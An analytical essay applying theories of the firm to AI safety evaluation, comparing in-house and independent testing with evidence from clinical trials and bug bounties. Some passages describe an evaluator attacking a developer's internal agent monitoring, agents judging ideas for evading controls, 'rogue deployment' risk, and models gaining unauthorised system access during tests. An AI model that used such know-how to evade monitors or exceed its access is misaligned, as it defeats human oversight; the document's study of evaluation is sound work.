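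Longpre points out that people who look for ordinary software flaws have legal protection at most major software companies, established channels for reporting flaws, and rewards, which at Google alone came to $12 million in one year. In 2025, people who found other kinds of flaw in AI systems tended instead to keep quiet, email a single company or post on social media. Developers have since begun to pay for reports of some of these flaws, as Anthropic did in its 2026 jailbreak contest.

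Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from bans and legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. In Hart's terms, the developer would give up a residual right, so a researcher could invest in a test without fearing punishment for the results.

A safe harbour would be an easy improvement, but it would need rules for deciding what counts as good faith. An attacker and a researcher may send a model the same requests, and a developer that cannot tell them apart has a legitimate reason to block both. A safe harbour would also apply only to models that researchers can already reach, so it would not help an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model or a developer's internal systems.

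### Buying the tester

Common ownership is the theory's standard remedy for hold-up, and AI companies have started to buy testing firms. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 employees and that more than 350,000 developers had used its software.

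Hold-up does not explain this purchase very well. The software is open-source and works with many companies' models, so most of its value did not depend on OpenAI. OpenAI said it wanted to build the technology into Frontier, the platform on which its business customers run AI agents. This better fits a result that Hart and John Moore published in 1990, that assets that are much more valuable together should have the same owner. Webster and D'Angelo expected to integrate their tests into the model and the systems that run it. That work would be specific to OpenAI, and an independent Promptfoo might have been reluctant to pay for it, but neither company gave this as a reason for the purchase.

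In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing its Evals product and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. In November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still available under the permissive MIT licence. The licence limits OpenAI's power, because anyone can copy the existing code and develop it independently. But OpenAI now decides what Promptfoo's team works on next and how well the tool supports competitors' models. The founders promised to keep supporting a wide range of models. Such a promise is hard to make binding because, as Grossman and Hart's theory explains, nobody can list in advance every way an owner might intervene.

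OpenAI may buy more such firms. In October *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, in The Information, described early talks with Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. But OpenAI chose a partnership to test its own defences, announcing in November that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would work alongside its staff to find weaknesses. It wanted expertise and approaches that differed from its own, although transaction-cost theory would favour keeping such a specific test in-house.

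Ownership can also fail to prevent hold-up. Hart points out that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is irreplaceable, because the manager can still demand a large raise to cooperate. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, finds that General Motors first invested in Fisher Body to gain access to the Fisher brothers' skills, and later bought the whole company largely because it feared the brothers would leave. The buyer of a testing firm with 23 employees faces the same risk.

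In-house testing can still work well for repair, because the developer can direct its testers to a new problem without negotiating and can safely let them build tools that are useless elsewhere. But it defeats the purpose of assurance, because the developer can also stop a test, move the testers to other work or keep the results private. Even if the developer never does so, outsiders can't be sure of this, so they have reason to discount favorable results.

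The two companies may still prefer a merger, because the theory assumes they weigh only their own gains. Suppose the test suite from the earlier example would be worth another 3 units to the public if an independent evaluator ran it, and arranging this by contract costs the companies 1 unit more than a merger. The companies get 4 units from a merger and 3 from a contract, so they merge. With the public's gain included, the contract would be worth 6 units and the merger 4.

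### Remedies that keep the evaluator outside

When Coase toured American factories as a student in 1932, he asked businessmen how they dealt with investments that served only one customer. They told him that contracts could handle the risk. For example, the customer might buy the special equipment in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith, which made car frames mainly for General Motors and used much equipment that suited no other customer. Coase later found that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

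A developer could likewise pay for the software that connects an evaluator's tests to the developer's systems. If this software accounts for 2 of the 6 units in the example, the evaluator risks only 4 of its own, and the 5.5 it expects to receive is enough to cover them. The evaluator should still own the tests themselves, or it will have nothing to take to another developer. Paying directly works for items that a contract can specify, such as software, but it cannot ensure that the evaluator puts enough thought into the tests.

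Access rights agreed in advance would directly reduce the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An agreement could name a level, a number of days and a right to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for scoping, disputes and publication in the company's 2026 pilot.

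Such rights are hard to enforce in time. If a developer delivers the model four days late in a one-week window, no court will act before the release. Klein and colleagues mention two ways around slow courts, arbitration and posting a bond that a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement. A developer could also agree to state prominently, alongside the results, any promised access it did not provide. This would be easy to arrange and would help readers judge how much weight to put on the test.

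Having several clients protects an evaluator in a different way, by raising the value of its work elsewhere. To serve them, the evaluator may have to make its test more general, much as the power company had to build farther from the mine. Suppose that a more general suite still costs 6 but is worth 9 to the developer and 4 elsewhere. The evaluator receives 6.5, which covers its cost, so it builds the suite. This creates 3 units of value, less than the 4 a tailored suite would have created, but the evaluator would not have built the tailored one. An evaluator with other clients also loses less if one leaves after an unwelcome report. But having other clients does not help with tests of one developer's internal monitoring, which have no other buyers.

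Long contracts rely on the value of future business. Suppose the developer promises 7 units for each new suite, which leaves it a gain of 3. Once a suite exists, the developer could pay only 5.5, saving 1.5. But the evaluator would then refuse to build the next one, and the developer would lose its gain of 3 on every later release. So it has good reason to keep its promise unless it expects the relationship to end soon.

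The same pressure on an evaluator is a serious problem for assurance. Klein and colleagues recommend paying a supplier enough above its costs that fear of losing the business keeps it from cheating the customer. An evaluator paid this way also has a reason to avoid giving the developer bad news. A long contract protects the evaluator's independence only if the developer cannot end or decline to renew the contract because of a result.

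A law can give evaluators access that a developer cannot withdraw. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, while California's SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent evaluators but lets developers choose not to use them. Even where audits are required, an auditor may still have to bargain for what it needs to see unless the law also specifies how much access it gets. And if only one or two auditors qualify, they could hold up the developer, so the state would need to approve several or regulate their fees. When only one developer needs a test, the evaluator cannot protect itself by finding other clients, and a legal right of access may be the only remedy that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

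## Tacit knowledge: what insiders know and what outsiders bring

An evaluator with a legal right to see everything can still miss a fault that the developer's engineers would notice at once. The engineers know from experience where their systems tend to fail, and they haven't written most of this down. An outsider may also know things about viruses or computer attacks that nobody at the company does. Who should run a test therefore depends partly on whose knowledge is harder to pass on.

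### Secret information and tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully write down or hand over. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how they do it.

Much of what developers hide from outsiders is secret but not tacit. A developer could send an evaluator its test results or the source code of a monitor in an afternoon. When METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. A law or contract can require a company to hand over such documents, but not an experienced researcher's sense that a test result looks wrong. An outsider can usually acquire that sense only by working with the researcher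 for some time.

A lot of useful knowledge is unrecorded, though it is neither secret nor truly tacit. An engineer could easily write down which alarms the team has learned to ignore, but has no reason to until somebody asks. An evaluator who can talk to staff may therefore learn such things.

### Shared know-how or better incentives

In 1992 the management scholars Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander argued that firms exist because they are better than markets at sharing and transferring the knowledge of individuals and groups. Colleagues develop a common language and common habits, so they can explain things to each other much faster than to an outsider. On this view, a firm has reason to do some work itself even if every supplier is honest, whereas Williamson's theory depends on the risk that some are not.

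The objection is that working for the same company does not by itself make people learn or share knowledge. An employee can keep useful knowledge to themselves, and a contractor who works with the same team for years can learn its language. In *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (2004), Azoulay asks why managers should know more about their employees' work than about their subcontractors'. He answers that employers can reward people for noticing things a contract does not mention.

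If good safety evaluation depends on shared habits, an outsider will be at a disadvantage until they have spent a long time inside the company. If it depends on incentives instead, an outsider who gains from finding the unexpected could do as well as an employee.

### Which clinical trials drug companies keep

Azoulay studied the people who coordinate clinical trials. A drug company pays doctors to treat the patients, and clinical monitors supervise the doctors and check their records. The company can use its own monitors or hire a contract research organisation. Monitors produce data by making sure the forms match the patients' charts, but they also produce knowledge when they work out why something is going wrong.

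Monitors of a drug trial at one biotechnology company made a discovery that nobody could have listed in a contract beforehand. The trial, of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, was enrolling patients very slowly, and the monitors noticed that private clinics lagged far behind academic hospitals. They traced the delay to a lung biopsy that each patient needed before joining. The hospitals could analyse it the same day, while the clinics had to send it to a laboratory and wait. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and enrolment improved greatly.

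Azoulay had records of 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. He could not observe how much new knowledge each trial required, so he used the share of its sites at academic medical centres as a stand-in. Academic doctors build careers on discoveries, and he argued that companies choose them when they hope to learn something unexpected. He then used a logit model, similar to Monteverde and Teece's probit model, to estimate how this share and other features of a trial affected the chance that the company outsourced it.

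Companies outsourced about 17% of the trials. For an otherwise average trial, raising the academic share from 61% to 100% lowered the estimated chance of outsourcing from 17.3% to 14.0%. Companies also outsourced more when a few sites treated most of the patients, which makes a contractor's data cheaper to check. Both results held when Azoulay compared only trials by the same company, or only trials of the same drug. The raw figures suggest a similar pattern. Companies outsourced about 9% of first-phase cancer trials, which usually test a drug in people for the first time, but 34% of ulcer trials.

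His interviews at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors suggest why. The contractors moved monitors between several clients' trials and based promotions and bonuses heavily on measurable output, such as how quickly a monitor resolved errors in the data. The drug companies kept each monitor on one trial or drug, and managers could reward good judgment. One manager said of the contractors, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Clients could not easily solve this with a better contract, because the contractors decided who worked on each trial, and some promised experienced teams and then sent beginners.

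The estimated effect of the academic share is modest, and companies do not choose doctors at random. They sometimes recruit well-known academics to give a drug credibility, which should weaken the link between the academic share and outsourcing. Azoulay looked for a weaker link in two groups of trials where credibility probably mattered more, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the check adds little. He also measured only what companies chose, not whether the outsourced trials missed more discoveries.

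### How far the comparison goes

A developer can check a sample of a contractor's benchmark scores. But a contractor with a deadline and a list of deliverables has little reason to pursue an odd result that is not on the list.

Drug companies worried little about losing valuable secrets through contract research organisations, which did not compete with them. AI developers worry a great deal about secrets, which is a reason to keep more work in-house than the drug companies did. A senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration also told Azoulay that the agency saw no conflict of interest when a company monitored its own trial. But the public has good reason to worry about conflicts of interest when AI developers evaluate their own systems, which is a reason to contract more of the work out. Azoulay's study is therefore more useful for judging who will notice a problem than for judging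 whose report people should believe.

Azoulay's argument about incentives also fits contractors better than independent evaluators. METR's researchers want to find what developers have missed, so they have good reason to follow up an odd result. If he is right, they could be as good at exploratory work as a developer's own staff, provided they can learn enough about its systems. Kogut and Zander's theory implies that this learning is the difficult part.

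### What each level of access can answer

Evaluators can learn more as a developer gives them deeper access, but the kind of access they need depends on the question. The table draws on the two papers by Charnock and colleagues, one on model access and the other on evaluators who work inside a company.

| What the evaluator can use | Question it can help to answer | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
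| The model's answers only | Can a user get dangerous help from this model? | Whether a failure shows inability, refusal or poor prompting |
| Internal signals and states | Does the model register something that it does not say? | What a signal means and whether it affects behaviour |
| Retraining on the evaluator's own data | What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | Whether a different method would bring out more |
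| Company systems, staff and documents | Would the developer notice misbehaviour and respond? | Problems that nobody thought to look for |

Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see only a model's answers can still estimate the upper limit of its dangerous capabilities if the developer gives them a version that does not refuse. The model's written reasoning can also help them tell whether it is refusing or unable to answer. But they cannot try every possible request, so their results depend heavily on their skill at prompting.

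An evaluator who can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word can estimate directly, and more precisely, how often it would give a dangerous answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Testing a retrained version of the model can reveal abilities that the original does not normally display. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because anybody can retrain those.

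To find out whether a developer's employees read the alarms from their monitoring software, an evaluator has to see the alarms and the records of what happened next, and preferably talk to the people responsible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments.

Background information also makes simple tests more useful. A developer can tell evaluators what it trained the model on, how it ran its own tests and what results it got. In a minimal case, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This gave METR some reassurance but no way to find mistakes in OpenAI's tests.

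Evaluators need the skill to interpret the information they are given access to. An evaluator who has never studied a model's internal activity will gain little from permission to record it. Sometimes neither the developer's experts nor the evaluator's can settle what the evidence means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive non-public information about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. In such a case, a better way of measuring may be more useful than more access.

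### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to them, and its staff answered his questions and commented on his work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

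Rein found several new weaknesses. Anthropic soon fixed some of them, one in less than a day. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its recently released model, Claude Opus 4.6. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but would not catch them all.

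Rein thought that many weaknesses were easy to guess, but that many others were "highly non-obvious without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure". An outsider with access only to the model would probably have missed these. But at least one serious weakness required little inside knowledge, and Rein found it using general skill in working with language models that he had before he arrived.

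Rein also tested whether AI agents knew enough to get past the controls themselves. He gave them 32 ideas for doing so, half of which a person had judged good, and asked them to tell the good from the bad. The best model got 59% right, only slightly better than guessing. A researcher who specialised in this field got about 90% on a sample of 12. Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring depended on the models' ignorance of how it worked. Most of this knowledge is secret or unrecorded and only a little is tacit, so that protection would disappear if a developer trained its models on the relevant code.

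The exercise is some evidence against a strong version of Kogut and Zander's theory. With good access and willing colleagues, a capable outsider learned enough in three weeks to find faults that Anthropic's staff had missed. But the exercise also supports their view that such knowledge is hard to buy from a distance, because Rein needed the staff and systems around him. It involved only one evaluator, one company and part of that company's defences. A better test would have an employee and an outsider search the same system for the same length of time, but nobody has published one.

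METR (2026) also reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report that month, using documents and other evidence, some of it not public. A reviewer can check from documents whether a company's argument makes sense. But a weakness that the company does not know about will not be in its documents, so finding one usually requires access to the system.

### What evaluators learned from non-public evidence

Rein's findings became part of METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means,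 motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

METR had found some of Anthropic's weaknesses by attacking its systems, but it relied much more on what the other three companies told it about theirs. A reader who counted the known weaknesses at each company could therefore conclude that Anthropic was the least secure, when it may only have been the most closely inspected. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it listed this as one of the ways its need for good working relationships had affected the report. Each company could also redact information about itself, or quietly leave the project before approving any of its non-public information for publication.

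Non-public evidence can also change an evaluator's mind without a visit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

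Those examples were secret rather than tacit, since Jurkovic and colleagues could understand them by reading a document. Anthropic could have published the same information, though it may have had good security reasons not to. Without the examples, the public has to trust the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

### What developers do not know

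Outside specialists also have tacit knowledge. An experienced virologist knows which laboratory steps usually fail and what to do next. They could turn only some of this into test questions, so they may need to work with the model themselves to judge whether its advice would help. A developer can hire a virologist, but someone who no longer works in a laboratory will gradually lose touch with current practice. This is a reason to use outside groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that has tested versions of models without the usual safeguards.

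Computer security is similar. Rein reported that an AI researcher with no security background could very easily get past monitors that had been among the best six months earlier. People who break into networks for a living might have found quite different weaknesses. An outside evaluator, however independent, will probably add less than a specialist from another field if their training is the same as that of the developer's staff.

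Insiders can also share a blind spot. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

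Anthropic's own employees found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, so exposing this gap in the company's search did not require METR's expertise. A developer might get part of this benefit by having a separate internal team request the same material, though that team may share more of its colleagues' assumptions than an outsider would.

Daily experience with a model can create blind spots too. Anthropic had relied on its employees' judgment to decide that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing them. Those employees know their own work better than any outsider, but they may not notice how much it has gradually changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive access to assess the models Anthropic had in July 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they had plausibly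 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement does not show that METR was right, but it gave Anthropic a reason to re-examine a judgment that would be hard to check from inside.

### When know-how leaves with the evaluator

A developer that hires a contractor may never receive the know-how the contractor gains on the job, and the contractor may take the developer's own methods to a rival.

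Drug companies have faced the first problem. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical outsourcing a threat to biopharm innovation; study* (2011) describes how researchers warned that companies could lose knowledge by outsourcing trials, and suggested shared computer systems, mixed teams and staff secondments. An AI developer faces the same loss if a contractor delivers a test score and leaves without explaining how the model nearly failed. Rein gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and the exercise also produced records of simulated attacks and a small test set for later use. Because he worked alongside Anthropic's staff, they could learn from him directly as well.

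The second problem is harder to solve. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. A confidentiality agreement can stop evaluators from copying documents, but they will still remember which approach worked. An evaluator working inside the company may also overhear things unrelated to the assessment.

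This could lead a developer to refuse a worthwhile evaluation. Suppose, for example, that finding faults through an embedded evaluator would be worth 6 units to the developer, and the resulting assurance would be worth 4 to the public. Supporting the evaluator would take staff time worth 2 units, and a serious leak would do the developer 50 units of harm.

- If the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss is 1. The developer gains 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and should admit the evaluator.
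- If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 5. The developer loses 1 and should refuse, although the developer and the public together would gain 3.
- The developer's break-even chance is 4/50, or 8%. If it also counted the public's benefit, it would accept a chance of up to 8/50, or 16%.

The calculation treats the developer's loss as a loss to everyone, which is not always right. If a rival learns a better way to monitor its agents, the first developer may lose an advantage, but the public is safer. If the rival learns how to train a more dangerous model, the public may lose more than the developer does. An agreement could let evaluators reuse the safety methods they learn and forbid them to pass on training methods, but safety and training methods often overlap.

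Developers can also use redaction to keep know-how from reaching rivals through a published report. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. This may have been a reasonable compromise, but the public got METR's judgment without most of the grounds for it, and METR's staff could still remember what had been redacted.

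To limit that risk, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off-site and imposing cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not work with a rival. But a cooling-off period stops the evaluator from using what they know at several developers, which was the main economic reason for sharing an evaluator. An evaluator who must wait six months between clients also needs another source of income, or a higher fee from the developer they have just tested.

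## Quality that a contract cannot specify: evidence from outsourced software testing and bug bounties

Even an evaluator with good access and the right expertise can do careless work. A report of no serious flaws may mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak, and the developer often cannot tell which. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, which a careful search would find 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. The two teams might submit identical clean reports, but the careful team's report would lower the chance of a flaw to about 17%, while the careless team's would lower it only to about 44%.

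In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. A driver whose mechanic replaces a part, for example, may never learn whether the old one still worked. A developer can confirm a reported jailbreak by repeating it, but a test that finds nothing is a credence good. A later disaster might show that the test was bad, but a long period without a disaster may only mean that nobody has yet exploited a flaw the test missed.

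### Cutting costs at the expense of quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Its main example is prisons. A contractor might save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards, and the contract may be too vague to prevent this. Whoever runs the service can also look for improvements that the contract does not mention.

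A contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving, while the government suffers the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor must negotiate a new price, and by assumption it gets half the gain. An employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change and bargains with it over the net benefit, so the employee takes lost quality into account. But the employee gets at most half the benefit, and less if the government could carry out the idea with somebody else.

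Let e be the effort that goes into cutting costs and i the effort that goes into improving quality. The saving is c(e), the quality lost through it is b(e), and the net gain from improvements is β(i). The share of these benefits that the government would lose by replacing the employee is λ. Each party then tries to maximise a different total:

- Society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i
- Contractor: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i
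- Employee: (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The contractor's total does not include the lost quality b(e), so the contractor cuts costs too much. The employee puts too little effort into both tasks.

Suppose someone testing a model could replace open-ended search with an automated script. The script takes 1 unit of effort to develop, saves 4 units and loses 3.5 units' worth of quality. The tester could also spend 1 unit of effort developing a new attack method worth 3 units.

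- A contractor gains 4 − 1 = 3 from the script, so it uses it. It also develops the new method, because half of 3 is more than 1. The total value is (4 − 3.5 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 1.5.
- An employee whom the developer cannot replace (λ = 1) would get half of 0.5 from the script and does not bother. The employee does develop the new method, for a total of 2.
- An employee with a λ of ½ would get only a quarter of each benefit. That is less than the effort in both cases, so the total is 0.

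The contractor does better than the replaceable employee and worse than the irreplaceable one. If no new method were available, both employees would do better than the contractor, whose total would be −0.5.

Hart and colleagues reach the same conclusions more generally. A contractor is better if cutting costs does little harm to quality, or if there is little room to cut costs and employees have weak incentives. In-house provision is better if cutting costs destroys nearly as much value as it saves, and either improvements are unimportant or employees have almost as much reason to make them as a contractor. In the model, the contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

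Running a standard benchmark is a good job for a contractor because the developer can easily check the work. Open-ended adversarial testing is harder to assign, because a contractor can easily skimp on it, but a salaried employee may have little reason to develop the new ideas it requires. The choice depends partly on whether the developer rewards its own testers for good ideas.

The model also assumes that both sides can see the quality of the work, even if they could not prove it in court. When a search finds nothing, the developer often can't tell how good it was, so it may fail to stop its own employees from taking shortcuts. Competition deters a contractor from taking shortcuts only if customers can recognise bad work and go elsewhere.

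Hart and colleagues also assume at first that the government acts in society's interest. When they relax this assumption, a corrupt politician contracts out too much, and one who wants to please public-sector unions contracts out too little. A developer has its own interests too, and if it would rather not find a flaw that delays a release, its control over employees will not improve the test. The model's case for in-house work therefore depends on the developer wanting to find faults.

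### Paying for what the buyer can measure

A developer that pays for performance to prevent careless work may get worse work instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

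In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same worker's attention. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work well.

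Suppose a tester has 20 days. Each day of benchmark testing is worth 1 unit to the developer, and each of the first 10 days of open-ended search is worth 3. A tester on a fixed salary who spends 10 days on each produces 10 + 30 = 40 units. If the developer pays a bonus for each benchmark score, the tester may spend all 20 days on benchmarks and produce only 20 units. The fixed salary works only if the tester will do a reasonable job without a bonus, which the theory assumes.

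Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure into another. For a developer, this would mean paying a contractor for each benchmark run and giving the open-ended search to people on fixed pay. Azoulay found a similar division of work in clinical trials. Unlike Williamson's theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom's gives a firm a reason to use employees even when asset specificity is low.

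### What bug bounties find

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for security flaws they report. The company can confirm each flaw before paying, so it doesn't pay for searches that find nothing. Bounties also leave unusually good records, which researchers have used to compare outsiders with in-house staff.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The Chrome programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, and the Firefox programme about $570,000 for 190. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost roughly as much as one full-time member of a browser security team.

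Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers* reports the study's estimate that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as employees. The advantage looks smaller when bounties are compared with the best employees. Google's most prolific in-house researcher found 263 flaws in Chrome, compared with 371 bounties by the article's count, which is lower than the count in the study's abstract. At Mozilla the figures were 48 and 148. The cost of the rewards also excludes the staff time needed to check reports and the hours outsiders spent finding nothing. Of 82 outsiders who reported flaws in Chrome, only three earned more than $80,000 over the three years. Google and Mozilla each appeared to have hired at least three of their best outside reporters, so the bounties also helped them recruit.

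Outsiders would add less if they only found flaws that employees were about to find anyway. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was the case, using 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders made 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of those on Firefox. In both projects, the flaws that insiders and outsiders found differed significantly in type, severity and location in the browser. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50% of insiders' reports.

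This is good evidence for using both groups, but it does not show that outsiders look for the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. About 63% of the exploited Firefox flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. The numbers are small, but a company that wants to stop attackers should probably pay more for reports of the kinds of flaw they exploit.

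Google tried something similar in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), using 957 flaws from 487 researchers. They estimated that doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more flaws overall. But the number of flaws found in the most sensitive systems rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month. Existing researchers found more of these flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined the programme.

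Pay evidently changed what people looked for, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the rate for the most sensitive systems is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud services during those six months, which may have attracted attention. Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same had no significant increase.

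AI-written reports, which take little effort to produce, have since made bounties harder to run. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the queue at the platform Bugcrowd grew by 334% over three weeks. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Other programmes now require a working demonstration of the flaw, limit how often newcomers can submit, or take a deposit that they keep if a report is spam.

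These rules deter good researchers as well as bad ones, but they don't affect attackers, who never submit reports. In Oyama and colleagues' main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, mainly because attackers find more flaws first. The rules save money only if checking is expensive enough, and the threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse should therefore accept many bad reports before making reporting harder.

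### Penetration tests and independent reviews

There is much less evidence on outsourced software testing and on penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its systems. A fair comparison would give the same system to equally skilled in-house and outside teams, with the same time and access. Companies rarely have a reason to pay for this, and they usually keep the results of their penetration tests confidential.

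Comparisons of testing methods show why a buyer should not judge a test by the number of flaws it finds. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* compared four techniques on an open-source medical records system. Automated analysis of the source code found the most flaws, but people who explored the system without a fixed script found more severe ones. A contractor paid the same amount for every flaw would have good reason to run only the automated tool.

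NASA has used independent reviewers for critical mission software since the 1990s. Its Independent Verification and Validation programme is separate from the development teams and has its own management and budget. This suggests that a technically strong organisation can still see a need for a second set of reviewers. But NASA cannot fly the same mission with and without the reviewers, so it is hard to say how many failures they prevent. They also review software that has written requirements, whereas nobody can write a complete specification of how a language model should behave.

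### Hours, findings and fixed fees

A developer can pay testers for their time, for their findings, or for a completed job. Each encourages a different kind of bad work.

| Payment | How the tester can earn more | What the buyer may fail to get |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Work longer | A reason to search well |
| By the finding | Report more flaws that qualify | Search where flaws are rare, and a record of failed attempts |
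| Fixed fee | Finish the job more cheaply | Thorough work that the contract does not specify |

Paying testers for each flaw they find works well for repair as long as the developer can easily confirm the flaw. But the same reward attracts less searching as a model becomes safer. Suppose that looking for a serious jailbreak takes 40 hours and the reward is $25,000. With a 5% chance of success, a tester can expect to earn about $31 an hour. With a 1% chance, this falls to about $6, and most skilled testers will choose other work. The developer would have to raise the reward to $125,000 to attract the same effort. If a bounty draws few reports, the model may have few flaws, or testers may not think it worth looking.

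An hourly rate or fixed fee is better than a bounty for a test that may well find nothing, because the tester gets paid anyway. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result removes any direct reward for a favourable finding, though an assessor may still hope that one will lead to more work. A bounty pays only for reported problems, so testers have a reason to exaggerate, but the developer can check their reports.

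A developer could also combine the methods by paying a fixed fee for a stated number of days and adding a bonus for serious flaws. The bonus gives the testers a reason to use the time well, and the fee keeps them searching when success is unlikely. Google similarly supplements its bounties with grants for leading researchers.

### Checking how hard someone looked

A buyer can measure the quality of a search directly by planting flaws and seeing whether the testers find them. Suppose a careful team has an 80% chance of finding each planted flaw and a careless team has a 30% chance. If the buyer plants five flaws and requires the team to find at least four, about 74% of careful teams will pass but only about 3% of careless ones. With more planted flaws, the buyer could tell the teams apart more reliably.

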